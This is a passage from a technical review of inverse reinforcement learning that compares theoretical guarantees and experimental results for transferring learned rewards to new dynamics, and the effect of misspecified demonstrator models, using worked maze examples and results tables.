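This leads to their first result. Suppose that each of two demonstrators loses at most ε̂ when judged by the learned reward, compared with the best policy for that reward. Then in an environment with any dynamics at all, a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most

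ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

of true value. Here η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the environment and the range of possible rewards. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

The second result covers a single demonstrator. One environment can't guarantee transfer everywhere, but it can guarantee a small loss in environments that are close to it. The relevant quantity is the largest principal angle between the source and the target, θ_max, and the loss is at most

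(2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²(θ_max)

where D is the largest possible distance between two candidate rewards. With perfect demonstrations ε̂ is zero, but the second term remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound θ_max by the size of the change in the transition matrix. If the passage from cell 2 to cell 3 in the maze starts to fail 1% of the time, their bound gives sin(θ_max) ≤ 0.16. If a wall closes it completely, the formula gives 15.6, which says nothing, because a sine never exceeds 1.

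Two source environments must differ from each other for the learned reward to transfer to any target environment. If there is only one demonstrator, the target must be similar to the source.

Large constants limit the practical use of the first guarantee. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor k^(2+H) × exp(2RH/λ), where k is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and λ is the temperature. For k = 4, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and λ = 1, this factor alone is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy removes the exponential dependence on H, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are still large and that they don't know whether the bounds are tight.

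The experiments support the qualitative prediction. Two demonstrators acted in a grid world where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. The wind came from the north for one demonstrator and from the east for the other. Stronger wind made the second principal angle larger. With 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations per environment, stronger wind also brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but shifted controls.

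### Asking for the most useful demonstrations

When demonstrations are expensive but environments are easy to change, a learner can choose the environment where each new demonstration will help most. For instance, changing an object's mass or friction costs a robotics laboratory less than hiring an operator. Villin and colleagues developed such a method for a fixed list of environments and proved that the learned reward transfers.

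They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so learning the reward means estimating the weights. The information an environment gives about the weights is the curvature of its optimal soft value, meaning how quickly the demonstrator's behaviour changes with the weights. In the example of one state and two actions at a temperature of 1, the curvature for the reward of one action is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking that action. This is 0.25 if the demonstrator takes each action half the time, 0.16 if they take one action 80% of the time, and about 0.01 if they take one action 99% of the time. The curvature is zero for raising both rewards by the same amount, because this doesn't change the probability of either action.

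The directions with positive curvature span the environment's identifiable subspace. This subspace contains every direction perpendicular to the reward changes that the learner can't detect from demonstrations there. The sum of the identifiable subspaces of all available environments is the part of the reward that the learner can hope to recover.

The algorithm has two phases. During the warm-up, it goes through the environments in turn and collects enough data for a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes, for each environment, the information gain

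gain = largest value, over all directions v, of (information about v in this environment) / (information about v collected so far)

and requests the next demonstration where the gain is largest. Suppose the learner has collected 100 units of information about one direction and 1 unit about another. Environment A would add 10 units about the first, and environment B would add 1 unit about the second. The gains are 0.1 and 1, so the algorithm chooses B, although A offers more information in total. Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in each environment is at most its gain times a number that reflects sampling noise and is the same for all of them. The rule therefore picks the environment where the guarantee is currently worst. (In their experiments they use a variant of the gain that combines all directions instead of taking the largest.)

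For a target that is not on the list, the bound on the loss has two parts:

loss ≲ (noise in the identifiable directions) / (number of demonstrations) + (sensitivity of the target to the unidentifiable directions)

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first part shrinks as the learner collects more demonstrations. The second is a bias that no further data from the same environments can remove. In the maze, a thousand more recordings with and without the wall between cells 2 and 3 would not show whether going right from cell 5 is rewarded for its own sake, but a few recordings from a maze with a wall between cells 5 and 6 would show this. The active rule reduces only the first part, and the second depends on which environments the experimenter makes available.

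### Active selection against copying

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 training environments with deterministic transitions and could observe 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. The researchers then tested the resulting policies in 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions. They built the training sets with a search that aimed for equal differences between all pairs of environments in "uniformly diverse" sets and unequal differences in "arbitrarily diverse" sets.

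The comparison includes an earlier method, environment design, which picks environments where the current reward estimate seems likely to perform worst. RIME, a robust imitation method, learns one policy from demonstrations in several environments and is meant to work under all of them. Reward learning from one environment, GAIL and cloning each used a single environment drawn at random from the set. The scores are worst-case losses multiplied by 100, with standard errors over 20 runs:

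| Method | Uniformly diverse training | Arbitrarily diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Environment design | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| GAIL | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
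| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| RIME | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

Reward learning from one environment did worse than cloning in both settings. This contradicts the simple version of the argument for learning rewards, that any reward that explains the demonstrations transfers better than a copy of the policy. A clone ignores the new dynamics, but an agent with a wrong reward seeks out behavior that the reward wrongly favors.

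The number of environments mattered more than whether a method learned a reward or a policy. In the uniformly diverse setting, going through several environments in turn instead of using only one cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, with the same learning objective and the same number of demonstrations. RIME, which learns no reward, reached 4.91, also far below the loss of the reward learned from one environment. In the arbitrarily diverse setting, RIME lost its advantage over that reward. Active selection of environments helped most in this setting, where its loss was about a third lower than that of taking the environments in turn.

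Villin and colleagues report that they deployed one policy everywhere for cloning and RIME, but optimised a new policy in each test environment for the other methods. This implies that they used GAIL's discriminator as a reward instead of reusing its policy, though they don't describe how they obtained a reward from it. A converged discriminator makes a poor reward, so GAIL's high loss is unsurprising, and it doesn't measure how well the policy GAIL learned by imitation would transfer.

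The labels of the training sets may also mislead. The search aimed for a second principal angle of 45° in the uniformly diverse sets but achieved an average of 0.03 radians, or less than 2°. The arbitrarily diverse sets averaged 0.57 radians, or about 33°, yet had higher losses. The angle between two environments therefore did not predict how useful a set of ten would be. Ten environments can together cover directions that no two of them cover, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that their bound may be loose for more than two environments.

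The version without a warm-up scored best, but the proof covers only the version with one. On the arbitrarily diverse training sets, the warm-up raised the loss by about 15% when it used a third of the budget and roughly tripled the loss when it used the whole budget. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need the warm-up because it already starts by choosing environments that cover new directions.

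### Learning from mazes without a solution

In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes of 49 cells, with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The active rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders evenly through the accessible cells, which shows that none of them is worth more than another. A demonstration that goes straight to the best goal gives much less information about those cells.

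A learner can also choose all the environments in advance, by calculating the information as if the reward were zero everywhere. This worked well on the random environments, but on the mazes it did worse than choosing them one at a time. The reward estimates made between choices therefore seem to matter when environments differ in what they reveal about a particular reward.

All these results come from small problems in which the learner can list every state and compute policies exactly. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator's temperature is known. The experiments used one feature for each state-action pair. Each update of the reward requires an optimal policy for every environment used so far, which would take a lot of computation for large simulations. The demonstrators were also unusually informative. Villin and colleagues used a temperature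 of 0.05, and if the random rewards had their maximum permitted size, differences between immediate rewards were typically about as large as the temperature. The demonstrators would then have tried inferior actions much more often than a skilled human operator would.

### When more environments are not available

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where there is only one source environment but the target is known in advance. According to Villin and colleagues, the paper provides guarantees for a limited number of demonstrations, provided that the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Demonstrations of the direct route through the maze would not meet this condition if a new wall forced the agent to take the bottom row.

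If several rewards still fit the demonstrations, the learner has to choose among them. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case policy, described earlier, protects against the most harmful possibility. Their *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes using centroids, which are averages over a set of rewards. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward also has the highest average return over the set.

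Maximising the average return and maximising the worst-case return can lead to different policies. In the three-state example with swapped actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the true reward gives 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B, while the folded reward gives 0.9 for action a and −0.9 for action b. Their average gives 0.45 for a, but a now leads to B, and leaving B contributes −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting. The total is zero for a, and likewise for b. An agent that maximises the average return is indifferent between a, b and any mixture of them, while the worst-case policy chooses each half the time. The average also depends on which rewards the set contains and how they are weighted, which the demonstrations do not determine. A demonstration in the swapped environment would settle the choice, because an optimal demonstrator takes b there under the true reward and a under the folded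 reward.

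## Which methods learn transferable rewards in large environments?

The guarantees for learning from several environments were derived for problems small enough to list every state. Villin and colleagues suggest extending their selection rule to neural networks by measuring information only in the network's last layer, but leave this to future work. Existing methods for large environments lack the guarantees. They modify AIRL by training a single reward on demonstrations from several environments, restricting the reward's inputs, or both. These methods have been tested on simulated robots.

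### One reward with several shaping terms

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended AIRL to several environments. Their version, AIRL-ME, trains a separate policy and discriminator for each environment i, with

fᵢ(s,s′) = g(s) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

All environments share the reward g, but each has its own shaping term hᵢ, because the value of future states depends on the dynamics. In the six-cell maze, cell 2 has a value of 9 originally and 5.90 once a wall separates it from the goal. A single h could not take both values, so part of the difference would end up in g.

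Kleine Buening and colleagues also let the learner choose where the next demonstration takes place. The learner keeps a set of candidate rewards R that fit the demonstrations so far, each with a probability. It then picks the environment T that solves

max over T, min over π, of E over R [best value in T under R − value of π in T under R]

The expression in brackets is the regret of policy π. The rule selects an environment where even the policy that best compromises between the candidates has high regret.

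Suppose two rewards are equally probable after demonstrations in the original maze: the true one and the wrong one from the earlier example, which also gives 0.95 in cell 5. Going straight to the goal is best under both, so the smallest regret is 0. With the new wall, taking the detour to the goal is best under the true reward, but stopping in cell 5 is better by about 0.36 under the wrong one. No policy is best under both, so the smallest average regret is about 0.18. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration in the altered maze, where the demonstrator's route shows which reward is right.

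The rule avoids mazes in which walls block every goal, because no policy loses much there. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard such mazes as uninformative, but Villin and colleagues' active learner often selected them. Regret measures how much a wrong reward reduces performance in the chosen environment, not how much a demonstration there would reveal about rewards elsewhere.

In a small maze with three goals and several strips of lava, the learner found all of them after three rounds of two demonstrations each. When the demonstrations all came from one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal.

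Calculating the probability of every candidate reward takes too much computation in large environments, so ED-AIRL, the version for neural networks, uses an approximation. It runs AIRL separately on each environment's demonstrations and treats the resulting rewards as equally probable candidates. It then picks the environment where a policy trained on the shared AIRL-ME reward has the highest average regret. After the first round, the only candidate and the shared reward come from the same demonstrations, so the second choice depends almost entirely on differences between two training runs. The number of policies to train also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

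### Choosing environments or drawing them at random

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a point-mass maze with added walls and on three simulated robots with altered bodies and gravity. Every method learned from 50 demonstrations. The methods that used several environments took them from 20 available ones, five for the robots and ten for the maze, while the others saw only the unaltered environment. The table gives average scores in ten new environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator:

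| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL-ME, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing environments by regret beat choosing them at random in the maze and on Swimmer, but only by about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors. On the other two robots, random choice did slightly better.

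On Swimmer, the cloned policy scored well above the demonstrator, and every learned reward did worse than copying. The old way of swimming evidently still worked after the changes, so there was nothing for a new policy to fix, and errors in the reward could only do harm. (Cloning's scores on Hopper, including those in the training environments and the standard errors, are identical to GAIL's on the half-cheetah, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

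The comparison favours reward learning in one respect. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a new policy on each learned reward in every new environment, but they tested the imitation methods' existing policies there without further training.

### A reward over compressed states

AIRL's reward can depend on every number in the state, including those that change for reasons unrelated to the task. An ant with two disabled legs moves its joints differently from a healthy one, although both are trying to run forward. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, therefore make the reward depend on a compressed description of the state. Their method, TraIRL, learns from at least two variants of a task and has three parts:

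1. An encoder, shared by all the variants, turns each state into a short list of numbers z. A separate decoder for each variant tries to reconstruct the original state from z. This arrangement is a variational autoencoder with several decoders. It encourages z to hold what the variants have in common, since each decoder can store the details of its own variant.
2. A discriminator D(z) learns to give high values to the demonstrator's states and low values to the learner's. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1. The difference between the two average values then estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the learner's states to make their distribution match the demonstrator's.
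3. A separate reward network R(z) changes in the direction of the covariance between D(z) and the gradient of R(z).

If R were a table with one entry for each z, the third step would change an entry by

p(z) × [D(z) − average D]

where p(z) is the share of samples with that z. The reward rises where the discriminator gives above-average values, and it changes most in common states. Gui and Doshi argue that a small network trained this way picks up the main differences between demonstrator and learner and ignores accidental ones.

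Their first experiments used two source variants and a target with no demonstrations. They trained a new policy on the finished reward in the target, as in the standard transfer test. I2L, one of the baselines, is an imitation method designed for changes in dynamics. The table gives scores as a percentage of what an expert trained on the true reward achieved:

| Target | TraIRL | I2L | RIME | AIRL-ME |
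|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, both legs working | 91% | 70% | 63% | 58% |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 87% | 77% | 65% | 62% |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 88% | 73% | 61% | 61% |

Each source variant of the half-cheetah had one leg disabled, and the source variants of the ant had other pairs of legs disabled. With ten source variants of the ant, TraIRL again reached 87% of the expert's score on the healthy ant, and I2L reached 74%.

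The encoder seems to have learned a sensible feature. When Gui and Doshi varied one number in the state at a time, z changed most with forward speed in both robots.

### How much depends on tuning

TraIRL's lead on the half-cheetah depends on the weight of the slope penalty:

| Penalty weight | Source, rear leg disabled | Source, front leg disabled | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
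| 5 | 4,499 | 4,314 | 3,989 |
| 10 | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| 100 | 173 | 156 | 150 |

A user who could see only the source scores would choose a weight of 1 and score 3,228 in the target, lower than any of the baselines. Gui and Doshi used a weight of 10 and do not say how they chose it. They ran the baselines with default settings. Halving a second setting, which controls how strongly the encoder compresses, lowers the target score to 4,541, about the same as I2L's 4,513. The appendix text gives TraIRL's best target score as 4,746, while the tables give 5,835. If the lower number is right, most of TraIRL's lead over I2L disappears.

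### What TraIRL's theory covers

Gui and Doshi call a learned reward transferable if a policy trained on it produces a distribution of compressed states in the source that is close to the one the optimal policy produces in the target. Their theorem follows from the triangle inequality. If optimal behaviour looks similar in source and target, and the learner matches the demonstrator in the source, the two distributions must be close.

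This definition leaves out the policy that someone would train on the learned reward in the target. Suppose walls enclose cell 5 in the source maze, and the learned reward is 1 in cell 3 and 2 in cell 5. The learner and the demonstrator both go straight to the goal. The target is the original maze, where the optimal route is the same, so all the distances are zero and the reward counts as perfectly transferable. But a new policy trained in the target can reach cell 5, and it stays there because it collects 16.2 under the learned reward instead of 8.1 in cell 3. It therefore never earns any true reward.

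Gui and Doshi base their claim that the reward is disentangled from the dynamics on the two general theorems of Fu and colleagues, which are false as stated. They usefully observe that merging states can make a non-decomposable environment decomposable, but the merged states must then have the same true reward, which the training does not guarantee.

The requirement that optimal behaviour look similar in the source and target environments limits TraIRL in practice. In one test, leg 0 did not work in either source variant and was the only working leg in the target. TraIRL scored 152, against 1,655 for the expert, and the baselines did equally badly. Retraining the encoder with one expert demonstration from the target raised TraIRL's score to 1,397.

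### Moving a reward to a different body

A larger change is to give the task to a robot with a different shape. TraIRL transferred a reward from the ant to the half-cheetah, where new policies scored 84% of the expert's return with one target demonstration and 75% with none. The version without demonstrations still required knowledge of the goal, because Gui and Doshi took states from the learner's own attempts, replaced the recorded speed with a high one, and used the altered states as examples of expert behaviour.

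*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns rewards from videos of several different bodies doing the same task, without recorded actions or a discriminator. The bodies may use different strategies, but all the videos show progress towards completing the task. For example, to put five pens into a cup, a human hand can scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time.

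XIRL trains an image encoder φ to represent this progress. It picks frame t in one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. If the round trip ends at a frame other than t, the encoder pays a penalty equal to the squared difference. The similarity search uses weighted averages over frames, so that the penalty has a gradient. The reward is then

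r(s) = −‖φ(s) − goal‖² / κ

where the goal is the average encoding of the videos' last frames and κ sets the scale.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL in a two-dimensional sweeping task with four bodies, a gripper and sticks of three lengths, using 1,000 demonstrations for each. They report that the learned rewards also worked for bodies missing from the training videos, and that some learners needed less practice with these rewards than with the true reward, which is given only at the end of each attempt. In another test, they learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm.

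However, a measure of progress can mislead the agent when the route changes. Suppose the encoder gives cells 1, 2 and 3 of the maze progress values of 0, 0.5 and 1, so their rewards are −1, −0.25 and 0 with κ = 1. Suppose it also gives the bottom row, which never appears in the videos, a progress of 0. After a wall closes the passage from cell 2 to cell 3, the detour has a discounted return of −3.44, while going to cell 2 and pushing against the wall has a return of −3.25, so the agent stays at the wall. This happens because the reward depends on how close the agent is to the end of the demonstrated route, whereas potential shaping would reward only changes in closeness.

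### New combinations of dynamics and goals

TraIRL learns one reward for one kind of goal. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) consider environments that differ in both dynamics and goal. Their half-cheetah can use the front leg, the back leg or both, and has to run or walk, forward or backward. Nine of the twelve combinations have demonstrations, and the method is tested on learning the other three. For example, it has no demonstrations of walking forward on the front leg, but it has demonstrations of other movements on that leg and of walking forward on the back leg.

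ConTraIRL trains two encoders by contrastive learning, which pulls the encodings of matching examples together and pushes others apart. For the dynamics encoder Φ_d, two expert states match if they come from the same dynamics and the same phase of the movement, whatever the goal. For the goal encoder Φ_g, they match if they share a goal and a phase. A second objective separates the demonstrator's states from the learner's. The reward adds two similarities:

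r = Φ_d(s)·z_d + Φ_g(s)·z_g

Here z_d is the average encoding of expert states that share the target's dynamics, and z_g is the average for those that share its goal. Both averages cover only the current phase. The encodings have length at most 1, so the reward is at most 2. If the target is walking forward on the front leg, z_d can come from the other front-leg demonstrations and z_g from the other forward walks.

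Gui and colleagues prove that the target policy matches both averages if the encoders separate the two factors exactly and some policy can match both. In practice the separation is incomplete. A classifier using the dynamics encoding could guess the goal correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The method needs hand-written rules that divide each movement into 20 phases, with different rules for different dynamics. It also needs 20% of the states from one expert demonstration in the target environment, and the learner trains there while the reward is still changing. The results therefore do not show how well a finished reward works in a new environment.

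All methods in the comparison received the same demonstrations, labels and target states. SFM imitates by matching the demonstrator's expected future features and learns no explicit reward. PCIL rewards similarity to expert states but uses one encoding for dynamics and goal together, and C-AIRL is a version of AIRL-ME that also receives the dynamics and goal as inputs. Scores are fractions of the expert's return on unseen combinations:

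| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| C-AIRL | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| RIME | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When only the dynamics varied, TraIRL and ConTraIRL both scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so TraIRL's poor results here come from the mixture of goals.

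ConTraIRL needed the expert states from the target. On the half-cheetah, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 with half as many of them and to 0.04 with none. The other methods that Gui and colleagues tested this way also scored close to zero without them. None of these methods, then, learned the new combination from separate demonstrations of each factor alone.

On a simulated robot that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts at unseen combinations, compared with 31% for SFM and 25% for PCIL. ConTraIRL's advantage was much larger here than on the four simpler robots.

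### Varied data, better features or adversarial training

Varied demonstrations have the clearest effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the total at 50 demonstrations, and spreading them over randomly chosen environments raised AIRL's score from 34 to 56 on Hopper and from 16 to 40 on the half-cheetah. In the maze, it made no difference in the new environments. Gui and Doshi found a similar pattern with TraIRL. A reward learned from the half-cheetah with a disabled rear leg scored 533 when the front leg was disabled instead, and the reverse transfer scored 832. On the healthy robot, these two rewards scored about 3,200 and 3,400, while the reward learned from both variants scored 5,835.

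Transfer also depends on the features the reward uses. Without the autoencoder's loss, TraIRL still scored above 4,000 on both source variants of the half-cheetah but only 1,084 on the target. Gui and Doshi also gave TraIRL's compressed states to AIRL, which closed 21% and 60% of the gap between AIRL-ME and TraIRL on the two ant targets. The rest presumably comes from how TraIRL fits its reward, or from tuning.

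The case for encoding dynamics and goals separately is less clear. Replacing ConTraIRL's two encoders with one cut its score on the ant from 0.93 to 0.27. Yet PCIL, which also uses a single encoder, scored 0.89 with the same data. The split seems necessary for ConTraIRL's objective, but other methods can do nearly as well without it.

These studies offer little evidence that AIRL's adversarial objective is responsible for the gains. With equal data, C-AIRL, the method most similar to AIRL, did worse on all four robots than SFM, which imitates without an explicit reward. The other studies lack such a broad comparison. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their cloning and GAIL baselines only on the unaltered environment, so RIME was the only imitation method that learned from varied demonstrations. Gui and Doshi compared TraIRL with RIME and I2L but not with a policy cloned from all the source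 demonstrations together.

Part of a method's gain can also come from information about the target task. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a simulated robot feeding a person and used it to teach the robot to scratch an itch. When both methods received an extra reward in the scratching task for reaching the itch, TraIRL scored −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2 and well ahead of I2L's −10.1. Without the extra reward, TraIRL scored −20.1 and I2L −19.6. Gui and Doshi did not train a policy on the extra reward alone, so it is unclear how much the learned reward contributed.

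## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as the method assumes?

AIRL's theory assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a fixed reward, in the same dynamics where the learner trains. Real people have habits, look only a few steps ahead and misjudge how their environment works. A good fit to their behavior is weak evidence that the assumption holds, because Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. An unrestricted reward can therefore reproduce a demonstrator's mistakes perfectly in the source environment by encoding them as preferences. A new policy trained on that reward in a target environment then pursues those false preferences. A state-only reward can't fit every policy, so a poor fit sometimes exposes the problem, but a state-only reward can also explain many mistakes.

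### A habit that looks like a dislike

Suppose the demonstrator in the six-cell maze learned the way to the goal when a wall still blocked the passage from cell 1 to cell 2. The wall is gone, but the demonstrator still goes down, right, right and up. The true reward is 1 per step in cell 3, as before, so the short route is worth 8.1 and the detour 6.56. A method that assumes a competent demonstrator needs a reward that makes the detour the better route, and a negative reward in cell 2 can do this. If that reward is −x, the short route is worth 8.1 − 0.9x, which is less than 6.56 when x is above 1.71.

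In the target maze, a new wall between cells 5 and 6 closes the long route, so the agent can only reach the goal through cell 2:

| Reward in cell 2 | Best route in the source | Value of the short route in the target | Best behaviour in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | Short | 8.1 | Go to the goal |
| −2 | Long | 6.3 | Go to the goal |
| −10 | Long | −0.9 | Stay out of cell 2 |

The rewards of −2 and −10 both reproduce the demonstrator's route exactly. In the source environment, copying the demonstrator's habit reduces the true reward by only 1.54. In the target environment, an agent with the −10 reward moves among cells 1, 4 and 5 forever and loses all 8.1 of the true reward.

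While the learner still tries cell 2 during training, all the discriminator's samples from that cell come from the learner, so each update lowers the reward there. Nothing in the demonstrations makes the reward stop falling at −2. Its final value depends on how long the learner explores, not on the demonstrator's preferences.

A recording from the target maze would help, because the demonstrator has to walk through cell 2 once the habitual route is closed. The recording would rule out penalties above 9 but not those between 1.71 and 9, so the learned reward can still include some of the false penalty for cell 2 even with data from a second environment.

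### Which mistakes leave the reward intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless when data are unlimited. They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator really follows a function g, the method assumes a function f, and it returns a reward R that satisfies

f(R) = g(true reward)

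The model tolerates the mistake if every such R is equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence in the source environment. The weaker one requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed demonstrator | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
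|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions stay the most probable and no action has probability zero | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong entropy weight only |

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistent the choices are. The maximum causal entropy model, which AIRL uses, has a similar formula, but its Q-values include the entropy bonus for later choices.

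Treating a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator as soft-optimal can reverse the learned preference. Suppose a person chooses between a narrow bridge, where three of the next four moves end in the water with a large penalty, and a wide road, where all four next moves are equally good. The true reward is −0.5 on the bridge and 0 on the road, the temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the bridge 38% of the time. A soft-optimal person would gain an entropy bonus of log 4 = 1.39 on the road, so AIRL's model can only fit the 38% if the bridge's reward is 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89 higher than the road's.

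A new policy trained on this reward with the same entropy bonus also takes the bridge 38% of the time, so the imitation looks perfect. If roadworks then leave only one safe move on the road, the entropy bonus there disappears and the policy takes the bridge 71% of the time, whereas with the true reward it would still take the bridge 38% of the time.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can't easily work it out from behaviour. However, under both standards, even a tiny difference is a failure. Knowing more about the reward can also remove the problem. For example, if only one transition is rewarded, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

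Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. This distance, from the STARC family, is zero only if two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

### A demonstrator with the wrong temperature

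A wrong temperature changes only the scale of the learned reward, but this matters if the new policy also optimises an entropy bonus. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues bound the resulting loss:

loss ≤ (assumed temperature / actual temperature − 1)² × C

Here C measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour responds to the scale of the reward. In the earlier example of two actions worth 2 and 1, if the method assumes a temperature of 1 but the demonstrator's is 2, the learned difference between the actions is 0.5 instead of 1. A new policy then chooses the better action 62% of the time instead of 73%. This lowers its expected reward plus entropy bonus by 0.028, which is within the bound of 0.049.

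The loss from the wrong temperature adds to the losses in their main bound, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

The proof also covers other mistakes, provided that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every training environment. This condition is extremely strict. With the settings of Villin and colleagues' experiments, the two rewards may differ by at most about 0.000005, where the reward itself has size at most 1. For a reward of the maximum size, a 0.001% error in the temperature is already too large for the proof to apply. The result explains how the error behaves but gives no usable guarantee for human demonstrators.

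### Small model errors and large reward errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's actual and assumed policies, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and learned parameters.

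The paper's first theorem shows that the method can get the reward badly wrong even when the demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. For any problem with continuous actions and any set of recordings, there is such a demonstrator for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, this quirk hardly changes the overall policy. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the method infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to affect exactly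 the actions that were recorded.

Their second theorem gives a bound under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × (model error, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits)

The condition requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. With unlimited data, the method therefore minimises a bowl-shaped loss that rises by at least cd²/2 at a distance d from the learned parameters, where it is lowest. At the true parameters, the loss is above its minimum by at most the model error. If d is the distance between the true and learned parameters, cd²/2 therefore can't exceed the model error, which gives the bound.

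The condition can fail for natural behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best action for low and high values of θ but not for values in between. Even when the condition holds, c can be small. If the demonstrator picks one of two actions 99% of the time, the curvature is about 0.01, so a model error of 0.01 allows a squared reward error of 2.

Potential shaping is the bigger problem for AIRL. It changes the reward but not the policy, so the loss is flat along such changes and c is zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say this assumption is false in most real-world cases. The bound therefore leaves out the errors that matter most for transfer. Hong and colleagues also give no bound on performance in new environments, because some dynamics amplify even small disagreements between the learned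 and true rewards.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a goal gave a reward of 3, a nearer waypoint gave 1, and moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the distant goal too often. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error grew sublinearly with the model error.

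Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the assumed model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards a policy cloned from them.

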